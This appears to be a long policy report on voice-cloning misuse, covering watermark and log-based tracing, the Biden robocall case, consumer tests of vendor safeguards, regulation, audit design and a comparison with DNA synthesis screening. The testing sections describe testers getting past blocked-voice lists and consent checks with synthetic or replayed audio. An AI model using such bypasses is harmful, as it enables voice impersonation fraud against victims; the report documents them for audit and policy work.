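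Server logs may be the most useful tool for tracing, although they receive less attention than watermarks. A vendor that stores scripts can transcribe a suspicious clip and search for the same words. This works even on a poor telephone recording if the words are intelligible, and a sentence or two is often enough to identify one request. The search fails when the customer has paid for a plan under which the vendor keeps no data, when the vendor has already deleted the log, or when the clip contains only a common phrase like "Hi Mum, it's me". Only the vendor can run the search, so investigators need to identify the vendor first.

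Matching a suspicious clip against the voices in customers' accounts is a poor substitute for any of these. In *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, Kato (2026) compared clones with recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors. With a general-purpose speaker encoder, about half the clones of people outside the group matched one of the actors, while 32% of one system's clones of actors in the group matched nobody. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors reduced the false matches to between 1.5% and 10%. That rate is still far too high for closing accounts automatically, though the matches could help a reviewer decide which accounts to look at first.

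### SynthID at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs began watermarking its audio in June 2026 with SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind. Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, writes that the mark survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to other file types, and that nobody can copy it onto audio from elsewhere. If the mark could be copied, someone could add it to a genuine recording to make it look fake. Fletcher promises a "high detection rate with a low false positive rate" but gives no figures, and doesn't mention telephone calls or neural codecs.

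ElevenLabs first watermarked text-to-speech from free accounts, which can't clone voices, so the clips most likely to impersonate someone were initially mostly unmarked. The company's *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* describes a plan to cover all subscription levels and products during July 2026. Audio from other companies' models available through ElevenLabs generally has no watermark.

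Anyone with an ElevenLabs account can upload a clip to its free public detector. According to ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, the tool looks for the watermark first and runs the classifier if it finds none. A positive result can come from either, though a watermark is much stronger evidence. A negative result is weak evidence that a clip is real, because the clip may be older than June 2026, badly damaged or from another vendor. Google lets people check for SynthID by uploading a clip to Gemini, Search or Chrome, but ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated* notes that these tools can't yet read the ElevenLabs version. Someone who suspects a clip is generated therefore has to try each vendor's detector.

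The public detector doesn't reveal who made a clip, which protects customers' privacy. ElevenLabs can trace audio to an account internally, and Fletcher mentions that every file gets a unique pattern. The company doesn't say whether it identifies the account from that pattern or from its logs.

### The Biden robocall

The best-documented attempt to trace a voice clone followed a robocall in January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received the call, which used a voice like President Biden's. The 39-second message included one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told Democrats to save their votes for November.

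ElevenLabs' own classifier at first failed to identify audio made with the company's tool. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that Bloomberg News obtained a recording from the state attorney general's office and ran it through the classifier, which gave a 2% chance that ElevenLabs had made it. Tuquero (2024), in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*, got the same result in March. Another free tool rated the recording "likely human", while a university's detector gave a 69.7% chance that it was synthetic.

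Pindrop, a voice-fraud detection company, had more success. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024) explains that the company's software removed silence and noise, reduced the audio to telephone quality and split it into 155 quarter-second segments. It scored each segment for signs of synthesis, and after the first two seconds the scores consistently indicated an artificial voice. Pindrop then compared traces in the recording with those of 122 speech systems and found a 99% likelihood that the caller had used ElevenLabs or a system with similar components. It could not be more specific because two vendors can build on the same published software. When Pindrop ran its cleaned recording through ElevenLabs' classifier, the score rose from 2% to 84%.

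A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said the classifier could recognise the company's audio only in the original file. That is a serious weakness in a tool for investigating phone fraud, since investigators rarely have the original. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the previous year's figure of over 90% for audio that had been passed through a codec or had echo added.

Pindrop's analysis pointed to a vendor but could not identify a customer. ElevenLabs reportedly traced the clip to an account and suspended that account, but it wouldn't comment, so its method isn't public. Its audio had no watermark at the time, so it most likely searched its logs. The company should also have had a billing record, but Murphy and colleagues couldn't establish whether it gave that record to the authorities.

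The public learned who was responsible from the people involved. Paul Carpenter, the New Orleans magician, told NBC News in February 2024 that he had made the audio in under 20 minutes for $1. Biometric Update reported that Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted hiring him. Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer had done some work for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but said in an interview that he had acted alone. He also denied that the call had reduced turnout, since Biden won easily as a write-in candidate.

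The penalties came mainly from the telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In August 2024, Lingo Telecom, which had transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression, which carries up to seven years in prison, and for impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

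Kramer had admitted organising the calls, so the acquittal doesn't cast doubt on the tracing. The jury apparently wasn't convinced that what he did met the definition of the crimes. Better watermarks wouldn't have changed that verdict, but they might have helped investigators identify the vendor sooner, though only if they had survived the telephone network.

### Why a mark rarely helps during a call

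For a watermark to help a father who hears his son's cloned voice begging for bail money, his phone, a calling app or the telephone company would have to run the detector during the call and warn him within seconds. He has no file to upload himself, and he would have to know which vendor's detector to use. By the time he has doubts, he may already have sent the money.

Telephone companies are well placed to check calls for watermarks because they carry the audio and already block some robocalls. Pindrop promotes a version of this idea in Shahbuddin's (2024) *Catching the Next Biden Deepfake Robocall*, although its software looks for signs of synthesis and doesn't depend on a watermark. To check for watermarks, a telephone company would need a working detector from each vendor. Vendors may hesitate to share them, because someone with unlimited access to a detector can use it to test whether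 they have removed the mark. A shared standard would help, but ElevenLabs and Google haven't yet made their detectors compatible, even though both use SynthID.

False alarms would become annoying. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which researchers commonly use, a household that receives ten calls a day would get a false warning about every ten days. A rate of 0.1% would reduce that to about one every 100 days, but the detector would miss more real watermarks. Many correct warnings would also concern harmless calls, such as a dental practice's automated reminder. A notice that says "this voice is synthetic" would suit both harmless and fraudulent calls better than a fraud warning, since a father who saw it while his "son" was speaking would realise that the call was a fraud. Phones would also have to analyse the audio on the device, or customers would be letting someone else listen to their calls.

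A missing warning could do harm if people took it to mean that the caller was real. Fraudsters can use a vendor that doesn't watermark its audio or run a model themselves, and their calls would trigger no warning. Families would still need to hang up and call back on a number they know.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide audio-generation systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be as effective, reliable and robust as is technically feasible. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and the transition period for systems already on the market appears to have ended on 2 December. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique or require the mark to identify the customer, so a presence-only watermark could be part of a compliant approach. People and businesses that publish deepfakes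 must separately disclose that the content is artificial.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after the legislature delayed it by seven months. It covers providers with more than a million monthly users, which exempts many small vendors. Covered providers must offer a free public detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate. The disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. A 16-bit watermark is too small to hold all this, but the law allows the disclosure to link to a permanent web page with the details. The public tool may not reveal personal information about the user, so investigators still have to go through the vendor to trace a clip to a customer. From January 2027, large online platforms must also let users see the provenance information attached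 to content.

China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further by requiring a label that people can hear. Synthetic speech that could mislead the public needs a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. Providers must also put their name or code and a content number in the file's metadata, and the rules encourage watermarks. A customer can ask for audio without the audible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

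An audible notice is the only one of these measures that a person on an ordinary phone call could detect without special equipment. It would help with automated calls from businesses that follow the law. But a fraudster could cut the notice out of the clip before calling, leaving investigators with only the watermark, if it survived, and the provider's records.

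## What independent tests found and how regulators responded

Most public evidence about vendors' controls comes from outsiders who opened accounts and tried to clone someone's voice, because vendors publish few results themselves. Journalists, campaigners and consumer groups did this at least five times between 2024 and 2026, and often only had to tick a box. Their tests were small and most are now out of date, but even a small test can show that a control is missing.

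### Politicians' voices

In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American campaign group, tested the six publicly available voice cloning tools with the most web traffic. Its researchers used each tool to try to generate clips of eight politicians from the US, UK and EU making five false statements each, such as an admission of election fraud. They counted a test as a safety failure if the tool produced a convincing clip in a recognisable voice. Of the 240 tests, 193 (80%) were safety failures.

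| Tool | Convincing clips | Blocked | Unconvincing clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechify | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| PlayHT | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Invideo AI | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| Descript | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Veed | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| ElevenLabs | 14 | 25 | 1 |

The 80% figure depends on sound quality as well as safeguards. The tools blocked only 25 attempts, so about 90% got through, including 22 that produced poor clips. Of those poor clips, 21 came from Descript, Invideo AI and Veed, which required a set statement as the voice sample. The researchers passed that check with synthetic speech, which may have made the clones worse, so the requirement may have helped a little. The researchers also decided which clips were convincing, though independent listeners would have been better judges.

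ElevenLabs accounted for all 25 blocked attempts. It refused to clone the five American and British politicians but accepted Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. It treated each voice the same way for all five statements, so its 40 tests are evidence about only eight voices. In NPR's report on the tests, Michigan Public's *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024), the company said that it blocked public figures "at high risk of misuse" and had more work to do. The other five companies didn't respond.

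Even the American voices were not fully protected. 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* describes tests in which reporters got past the blocked-voice list and cloned Joe Biden and Taylor Swift. ElevenLabs may have changed its system between the two investigations, but the tests also differed. The campaign group made the same ordinary requests for each politician, while 404 Media looked for a way around the block. A list that stops every ordinary request can still fail when someone deliberately tries to bypass it.

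### Private people's voices

Other testers used voices that no blocked-voice list would cover. In June 2024, Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* examined the barriers an ordinary user faced in eight tools. Only Respeecher, which sells to film and game studios, seemed to verify permission. It had customers explain their project through a contact form and required a signed agreement. Descript and Veed checked that the user had read a set script, but accepted a synthetic voice reading it. Most of the others relied on users to attest that they had permission.

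Veed's co-founder called the synthetic reading "an unrealistic use case", because someone who already has a clone from one tool has little reason to make another elsewhere. That objection is fair for a fraudster who needs only one short clip, but weaker if the second tool produces better speech or, as Veed does, video. Proof News acknowledged that its review was not comprehensive, and it did not say how many attempts it made with each tool.

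Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published the best-known study in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio with six products. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, reports that they easily succeeded with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These four companies only asked customers to attest that they had consent. Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo also required only a name, an email address or both to open an account, while ElevenLabs charged $5. Descript's account requirements were equally minimal, but it did check consent.

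Resemble AI charged $1 and required a live recording. Some news reports say five of the six products failed, apparently because they count Resemble. NBC Miami reported that the researchers got past Resemble's check with replayed audio, but IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) adds that the resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation. Whether the check failed depends on whether the test was about making any clone or a usable one.

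Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so its results don't mean that two-thirds of the market lacks a consent check. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes other limits, including the small sample, the reliance on companies' own information and the failure of some companies to reply. Using a single employee's voice matters less, because a tick box works the same way for everyone and one successful clone shows that it can't stop unauthorised cloning.

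Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs responded by citing its customer screening, Voice CAPTCHA, blocked-voice list and signed metadata. None of these had prevented the clone in the test. The company's spokesperson had told Proof News that Voice CAPTCHA applied to professional clones, and the blocked-voice list covered public figures. ElevenLabs could truthfully list Voice CAPTCHA as a safeguard even though it didn't apply to the product most fraudsters would use.

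### The Speechify complaint

On 27 July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. It had worked with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who opened free and paid accounts on the company's reading app and on Speechify Studio, its product for making voice-overs. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) covers four kinds of control:

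- **Sign-up.** Both products required only an email address to open an account, and the testers found no identity check.
- **Consent.** Studio asked for a reading of a set script but accepted a recording of different words. The user then ticked a box and typed a name, which nobody verified.
- **Public figures.** The testers cloned Joe Biden and made the clone repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall. They also found a stock voice called "Mr. President", which Speechify's blog had advertised as a Barack Obama simulator, and could find no sign that Obama had licensed it.
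- **Scripts.** Studio read out known scams, including a fake tax demand and a grandchild's plea for bail, without a warning or a refusal.

These results are more detailed than those of Consumer Reports, but they come from an organisation arguing for enforcement. The complaint gives no count of attempts and no refusal rate for innocent users. Its claim that fraudsters could use Speechify without leaving any trail to a real person seems too strong. According to the complaint itself, Studio's free plan excluded cloning and the cheapest plan with cloning cost $19 a month, so many cloners would leave a billing record. But the testers found that the limits on free accounts didn't always hold across the two products.

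The evidence on script screening is also incomplete. Speechify states in its Studio terms that it doesn't proactively monitor uploads, and in the tests it generated audio for several obvious scams. The tests don't establish whether it would have acted if someone had later reported the audio. Speechify doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the complaint.

### What has changed since

Less than two months after the complaint, Speechify began requiring a consent challenge for clones made through its API. There is no public evidence that the complaint caused the change, though the timing suggests a connection; the company may have been planning it for months. Speechify has documented the change only for developers, while the students tested the consumer services. Someone would have to test Studio again to find out whether it still accepts the wrong words.

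Other vendors have changed too. In June 2024, weeks after the Center for Countering Digital Hate used Veed to clone all eight politicians in its test, Veed told Proof News that it had recently started blocking well-known politicians and celebrities. ElevenLabs has since enlarged its blocked-voice list and apparently extended Voice CAPTCHA to some instant clones. The older results therefore show which controls were missing at the time, but they are too dated for choosing a vendor in late 2026.

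### How to run a better audit

A better audit would measure how often a control fails, including how often it rejects honest users. It could start with pairs of volunteers who agree in writing to let each other try to clone their voices. Each volunteer would first try to clone their own voice, which measures false rejections, and then their partner's, which measures false acceptances. With permission, the auditors could also submit replayed and synthetic recordings of the volunteers. They should recruit people with different accents, ages and speech difficulties, because a check can work badly for one group even when its average error rate is low.

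To test a blocked-voice list without making fake speeches by real politicians, the vendor could temporarily add some volunteers to it. Auditors could then submit recordings of them that the vendor hadn't seen and count how many got through. Recordings of volunteers not on the list would show how often it blocks innocent people. To test script screening, auditors would need to pair each scam script with a harmless counterpart, such as a bank's warning about the same scam, to check whether the filter can distinguish them.

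Auditors should repeat these tests on free, paid, business and API accounts, since a vendor may not protect every product. They should also record where each attempt stopped, because a refusal, a software crash and a poor clone all leave the tester without a convincing voice, but only the refusal shows that a safeguard worked. Listeners who don't know which vendor made a clip can judge its quality separately.

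The number of attempts matters most when nothing gets through. Suppose that auditors try to pass a consent check 30 times and fail every time. If the check's true false acceptance rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no successes would be

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. That is unlikely but far from impossible. Statisticians usually report the highest rate that would still give at least a 5% chance of the observed result. With no successes in *n* independent attempts, that upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

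| Attempts, none successful | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Thirty attempts without a failure are too few to distinguish an excellent check from one that lets through nearly one impostor in ten. Exposing a bad check takes far fewer. If a check accepts half of all impostors, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five attempts will get through.

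The calculation assumes independent attempts. Thirty attempts by three people are closer to three independent tests than to thirty, because a system that rejects someone's voice once will probably reject it again. Auditors therefore learn more by recruiting new speakers than by repeating attempts, although they need some repeats to see whether persistent users eventually get through. Measuring false rejections also takes a decent sample. If a check refuses 2 of 100 honest speakers, the true false-rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

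Every result needs a date, an account type and, where possible, a software version. A vendor could run a small set of tests after each update and commission a full audit once a year. Some tests should be unannounced, because a vendor that recognises the auditors' accounts could treat them differently. Auditors need advance permission for these tests, since ElevenLabs, for one, treats failed attempts to break its rules as violations. Brookman notes that Consumer Reports has asked lawmakers to change laws that impede good-faith research. Auditors can reduce the risk to the public by publishing error rates, giving the vendor the details privately and deleting the clones.

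### Senator Hassan's questions

Outside auditors still can't learn how many real abusers a vendor catches. Senator Hassan asked ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED for that information in letters dated 16 April 2026. The letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee, contains ten main questions. Besides enforcement figures, she asked whether ElevenLabs requires live recordings, how it protects children's voices and who is liable under its contracts when a customer misuses the service.

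Some of her concerns do not involve consent. She points out in the letter that ElevenLabs advertised "hundreds of high quality flirty AI voices", which a romance scammer could use without copying anyone's voice.

Axios reported that the letters did not accuse any of the four companies of wrongdoing. None of the companies appears to have published a full answer. Hassan is the committee's senior Democrat, not its chair, so she ordinarily can't force a company to answer, though she can embarrass one that ignores her. A regulator with investigative powers could demand the same figures.

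### Weak safeguards as an unfair practice

The FTC is the obvious federal agency to act, since Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* suggested in 2025 that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

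In its complaint, the Consumer Federation of America applies this test to Speechify. It argues that impersonation can cost victims money and damage their reputations. Victims can't avoid the harm, it says, because most have never used Speechify and don't know that someone has uploaded their voice. It also argues that better checks are affordable, so the convenience of skipping them can't justify the harm.

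The second step is the most convincing. The first is harder, because a fraudster stands between the vendor and the victim, and the complaint relies mainly on national figures for impostor fraud of every kind. Still, the FTC won a comparable case against Neovi, whose website let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Neovi argued that its users had committed the fraud, but in 2010 a federal appeals court held that the company had also caused the injury. The FTC had evidence of a large number of suspect cheques. It would want similar evidence about a voice cloning vendor, which is one reason Hassan's unanswered questions matter.

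The third step depends on how many honest customers stricter checks turn away, which the complaint mostly leaves out. The FTC could more easily defend requiring a working consent challenge than requiring a passport from every user.

The complaint also alleges deception. When Studio asks someone to read a script, that person may reasonably assume that Speechify checks the reading. This claim is easier to prove because it concerns the company's own conduct and doesn't require tracing a scam call. But the remedy is weaker, because Speechify could stop misleading customers by removing the script, which would leave everyone else no better protected.

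### The unfinished impersonation rule and the Rytr order

In February 2024, the FTC finalised a rule against impersonating governments and businesses and proposed extending it to individuals, which would cover a caller who pretends to be someone's grandson. The extension could also cover companies that supply the tools. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Issues Supplemental Rulemaking to Combat Impersonation Fraud* (2024) explains that the proposal would make suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their goods or services would be used for illegal impersonation.

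"Reason to know" could be read narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, a vendor is liable only if it ignores signs that a particular customer is a fraudster, such as hundreds of generated pleas for bail money. This would reward companies that avoid looking at their customers' activity. On a broad reading, published tests and news reports would be enough to put every vendor on notice, so even a careful vendor could be liable for abuse it couldn't detect.

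The FTC had already postponed a decision on supplier liability once. Its December 2024 notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, says the agency wanted to analyse the idea further after a 2023 hearing. The rule on individuals remains unfinished. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, Consumer Reports asks the agency to resume work on it and to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams.

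The FTC has since become more reluctant to hold toolmakers responsible. In 2024 it sued Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. The agency alleged that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature was probably useful only for deceiving people. Rytr settled without admitting liability and agreed to stop offering it. Two Republican commissioners dissented, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, and one of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman.

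The FTC withdrew the Rytr order in December 2025, under Ferguson. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* gives two grounds: the alleged facts did not violate Section 5, and the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. The second ground came from the White House's AI Action Plan, which the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* cites as the reason for reviewing past cases. The law firm Alston & Bird quotes the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau objecting to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner".

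Under that reasoning, a case against a voice cloning vendor would be difficult if it rested only on what testers created. Voice cloning also has far more legitimate uses than a generator of fake testimonials does. A case would be stronger if it alleged that a safeguard doesn't do what the company implies, or if it relied on records of actual fraud. State attorneys general can bring their own cases under state law and don't have to share the FTC's view.

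### Laws aimed at toolmakers

Tennessee has gone further than most states with its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024. The Act protects a person's voice against unauthorised commercial use and allows lawsuits against anyone who offers a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. A general cloning service would argue that its primary purpose is authorised cloning, and many customers would support that claim. A plaintiff would look for contrary evidence in the service's advertising. The Consumer Federation of America, which cites the Act against Speechify, notes that the company's website promised to "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and suggested celebrity voices for pranks.

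The federation also cites Pennsylvania's law against digital forgery. Its strongest example under that law is probably the Obama voice, because Speechify itself offered it. Prosecutors wouldn't need to decide how far a toolmaker is responsible for its customers, but they would still have to prove the intent the law requires.

The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the US a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. An earlier version, introduced in 2025, covered products that were designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people, had little other commercial use or were marketed for that purpose. That wording was unlikely to cover an ordinary vendor with a working consent check, but it might have covered one that advertised celebrity pranks. The revised bill cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026 and then stalled in the full Senate.

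Much of the debate has been about websites that host clips rather than companies that make clones. Before the committee vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could owe up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as remove them on request.

### The free-speech and Section 230 objections

Large penalties give platforms a reason to remove too much, because leaving up an illegal clone risks a heavy payment and deleting a lawful parody usually risks only a complaint. The ELVIS Act exempts uses that the First Amendment protects, and earlier versions of NO FAKES made exceptions for news, commentary and satire. But platforms have to act months or years before a court decides whether an exception applies.

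Holding toolmakers liable could also suppress lawful satire, because a vendor that requires the speaker's consent for every clone blocks parodies too. Supporters of such rules can reply that comedians can still do impressions and that the Constitution doesn't protect fraud. Those arguments justify blocking family-emergency scams better than they justify blocking satire that depends on a politician's exact voice.

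Vendors may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. A forum is usually not liable for a defamatory post by one of its users. The protection doesn't apply to content that the service helped create or develop.

The Consumer Federation of America argues that a voice cloning vendor falls outside the protection because its model produces audio that didn't exist before. A Speechify user uploads a few seconds of speech and some text, and Speechify generates the new audio. The federation also relies on *Lemmon v. Snap*, a 2021 case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. The appeals court allowed the claim because it concerned the design of Snapchat's product rather than anything a user had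 published. By analogy, leaving out a consent check would also be a design decision.

A vendor would answer that the customer chose the voice and wrote the lie. In *Roommates.com* (2008), which the federation also cites, the same court distinguished services that contribute to what makes content illegal from those that offer neutral tools. A bail scam is illegal because of the false story and the demand for money, which both come from the customer. However, an unauthorised clone may be illegal in some states whatever it is used to say, and the vendor's software makes that clone. Section 230 is therefore probably a better defence against claims about fraudulent words than against claims about the copied voice.

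The federation adds that Section 230 lets states enforce their own laws if they are consistent with it. But a court must still decide whether a particular claim meets that condition. The 2025 version of NO FAKES would have avoided the dispute by classifying its new right as intellectual property, which Section 230 excludes from its protection.

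## How DNA synthesis companies screen orders, and what carries over

Companies that make DNA to order ran into a similar problem about twenty years before voice cloning vendors did. Nearly all their customers are honest, but a few could do great harm, and an order rarely shows which kind of customer placed it. The industry began with voluntary checks, then agreed on a common protocol, and now faces government verification in the United States. Outsiders have also tested parts of the system.

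A biologist who needs a gene uploads its sequence, a string of letters that each stand for a chemical unit called a nucleotide. The company builds the molecule and ships it. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. The danger of synthetic DNA became widely known in 2002, when scientists in New York State made infectious poliovirus from synthetic genetic material. In *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) argue that this changed the debate because the scientists had started without any live virus.

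### What happens to an order

A new customer gives a name, an institution, contact details and a delivery address. The company checks that these are consistent and looks for the name on government watchlists. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compared four sets of rules and guidance from 2024 and found that all of them call for an identity check on every customer, whatever they order.

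Software then compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences of concern, meaning genetic sequences that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most customers never order such a sequence, so the company fills their orders without further questions. A match may still be harmless, because dangerous organisms also have genes for basic biological functions. Some screening tools therefore rank matches by risk. UltraSEQ, made by the research organisation Battelle, uses five levels.

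After a worrying match, staff ask the customer for evidence that they are a genuine researcher and, separately, that they have a good reason to want this particular sequence. A virologist might support the first with publications and a university profile, and the second with a research grant and the signature of the institution's biosafety officer. The company fills the order if the evidence is good enough. Otherwise it refuses, and it can report the customer to the FBI.

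The company keeps a record in every case. US guidance from 2010 recommended keeping records for eight years, the time limit for prosecuting someone who possesses certain biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

### From a voluntary protocol to a purchasing condition

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* exposed gaps in the early checks by ordering a short piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name, using the address of a London house. The reporter had taken scientists' advice on keeping the hazard low. Many suppliers at the time screened only some of their orders, or none.

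Suppliers then argued about how much human review to pay for. In 2009 two of the largest proposed automatically comparing orders with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would be faster and cheaper than having an expert examine each match. Critics thought the proposal was weaker than many firms' existing screening, and the two companies dropped it within a few months. That November they joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its protocol required software to screen every order and a human expert to review possible pathogen or toxin matches.

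The US government issued its own voluntary guidance in 2010. The 2023 revision extended it to more kinds of DNA and RNA, shorter sequences, resellers, and makers of benchtop synthesizers, which let laboratories make their own DNA. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* compares the two versions.

Under the 2024 framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding were to buy only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework, starting in April 2025. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* gave suppliers a sample declaration form. But in January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded the executive order behind the framework, before the responsible agencies had produced the technical standards and stress tests that the order required. A new executive order in May 2025 instructed the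 government to revise or replace the framework.

### The rules in December 2026

In September 2026, the health department's page still listed the replacement as pending. The White House issued it on 5 November, 15 months late, as the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes the main requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

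The 2024 framework mostly required suppliers to declare that they screened orders. The biggest change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now write the standards and verify screening services against them. NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A violation by a buyer can end a grant immediately and bar the recipient from federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

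The policy doesn't cover private buyers. A supplier that serves both private and covered buyers may screen everyone for convenience, but one with only private customers can save money by screening nobody. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes three American specialists who broadly welcome the policy but worry about its reach. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will extend the checks to all customers. Drew Endy of Stanford says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy applies only in the United States and that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it.

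Other laws still apply to private orders. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that suppliers may not provide certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorised people, whoever is paying. A supplier therefore needs at least some screening to avoid breaking the law by accident.

Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require every supplier selling to US customers to conduct screening, with audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since 31 August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill is likely to pass before this Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would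 have to reintroduce them in the next one.

Some American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for screening to be required by law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' reasons may be partly commercial, since a company that pays for screening can lose orders to a cheaper one that doesn't.

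Under the UK's voluntary guidance, published in October 2024, suppliers ask customers to update their details every 18 months. The EU's proposed Biotech Act, introduced in December 2025 and still under consideration in mid-2026, would legally require screening and customer checks and would cover benchtop machines. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) points out that many suppliers in poorer countries have no mandate at all. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American requirements could spread screening abroad anyway, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

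### What customer checks cost

Checking a customer costs roughly ten times as much per order as checking a sequence, according to Acelas and colleagues. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026) summarises their experiment. They gave human screeners and five AI models 41 customer profiles, each paired with a simulated order for a sequence of concern, and asked them to check affiliations, email domains, sanctions lists and past research.

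Human screening cost $14.04 per customer, or about 16 minutes of work at the assumed wage of $54 an hour. The cost fell to $1.18 when the best AI model gathered the information and a person reviewed its report. That model passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for the human screeners. The saving is probably more reliable than the difference in pass rates, since 41 profiles is a small sample. Acelas and colleagues think a person should still make the final decision. They used models from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

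As DNA became cheaper, the cost of an expert's time took up a larger share of the revenue from each order, and suppliers raised this with the government as early as 2020. The problem is worse for voice cloning vendors, because a single $14.04 check would use up more than two months' revenue from a $6 monthly subscription.

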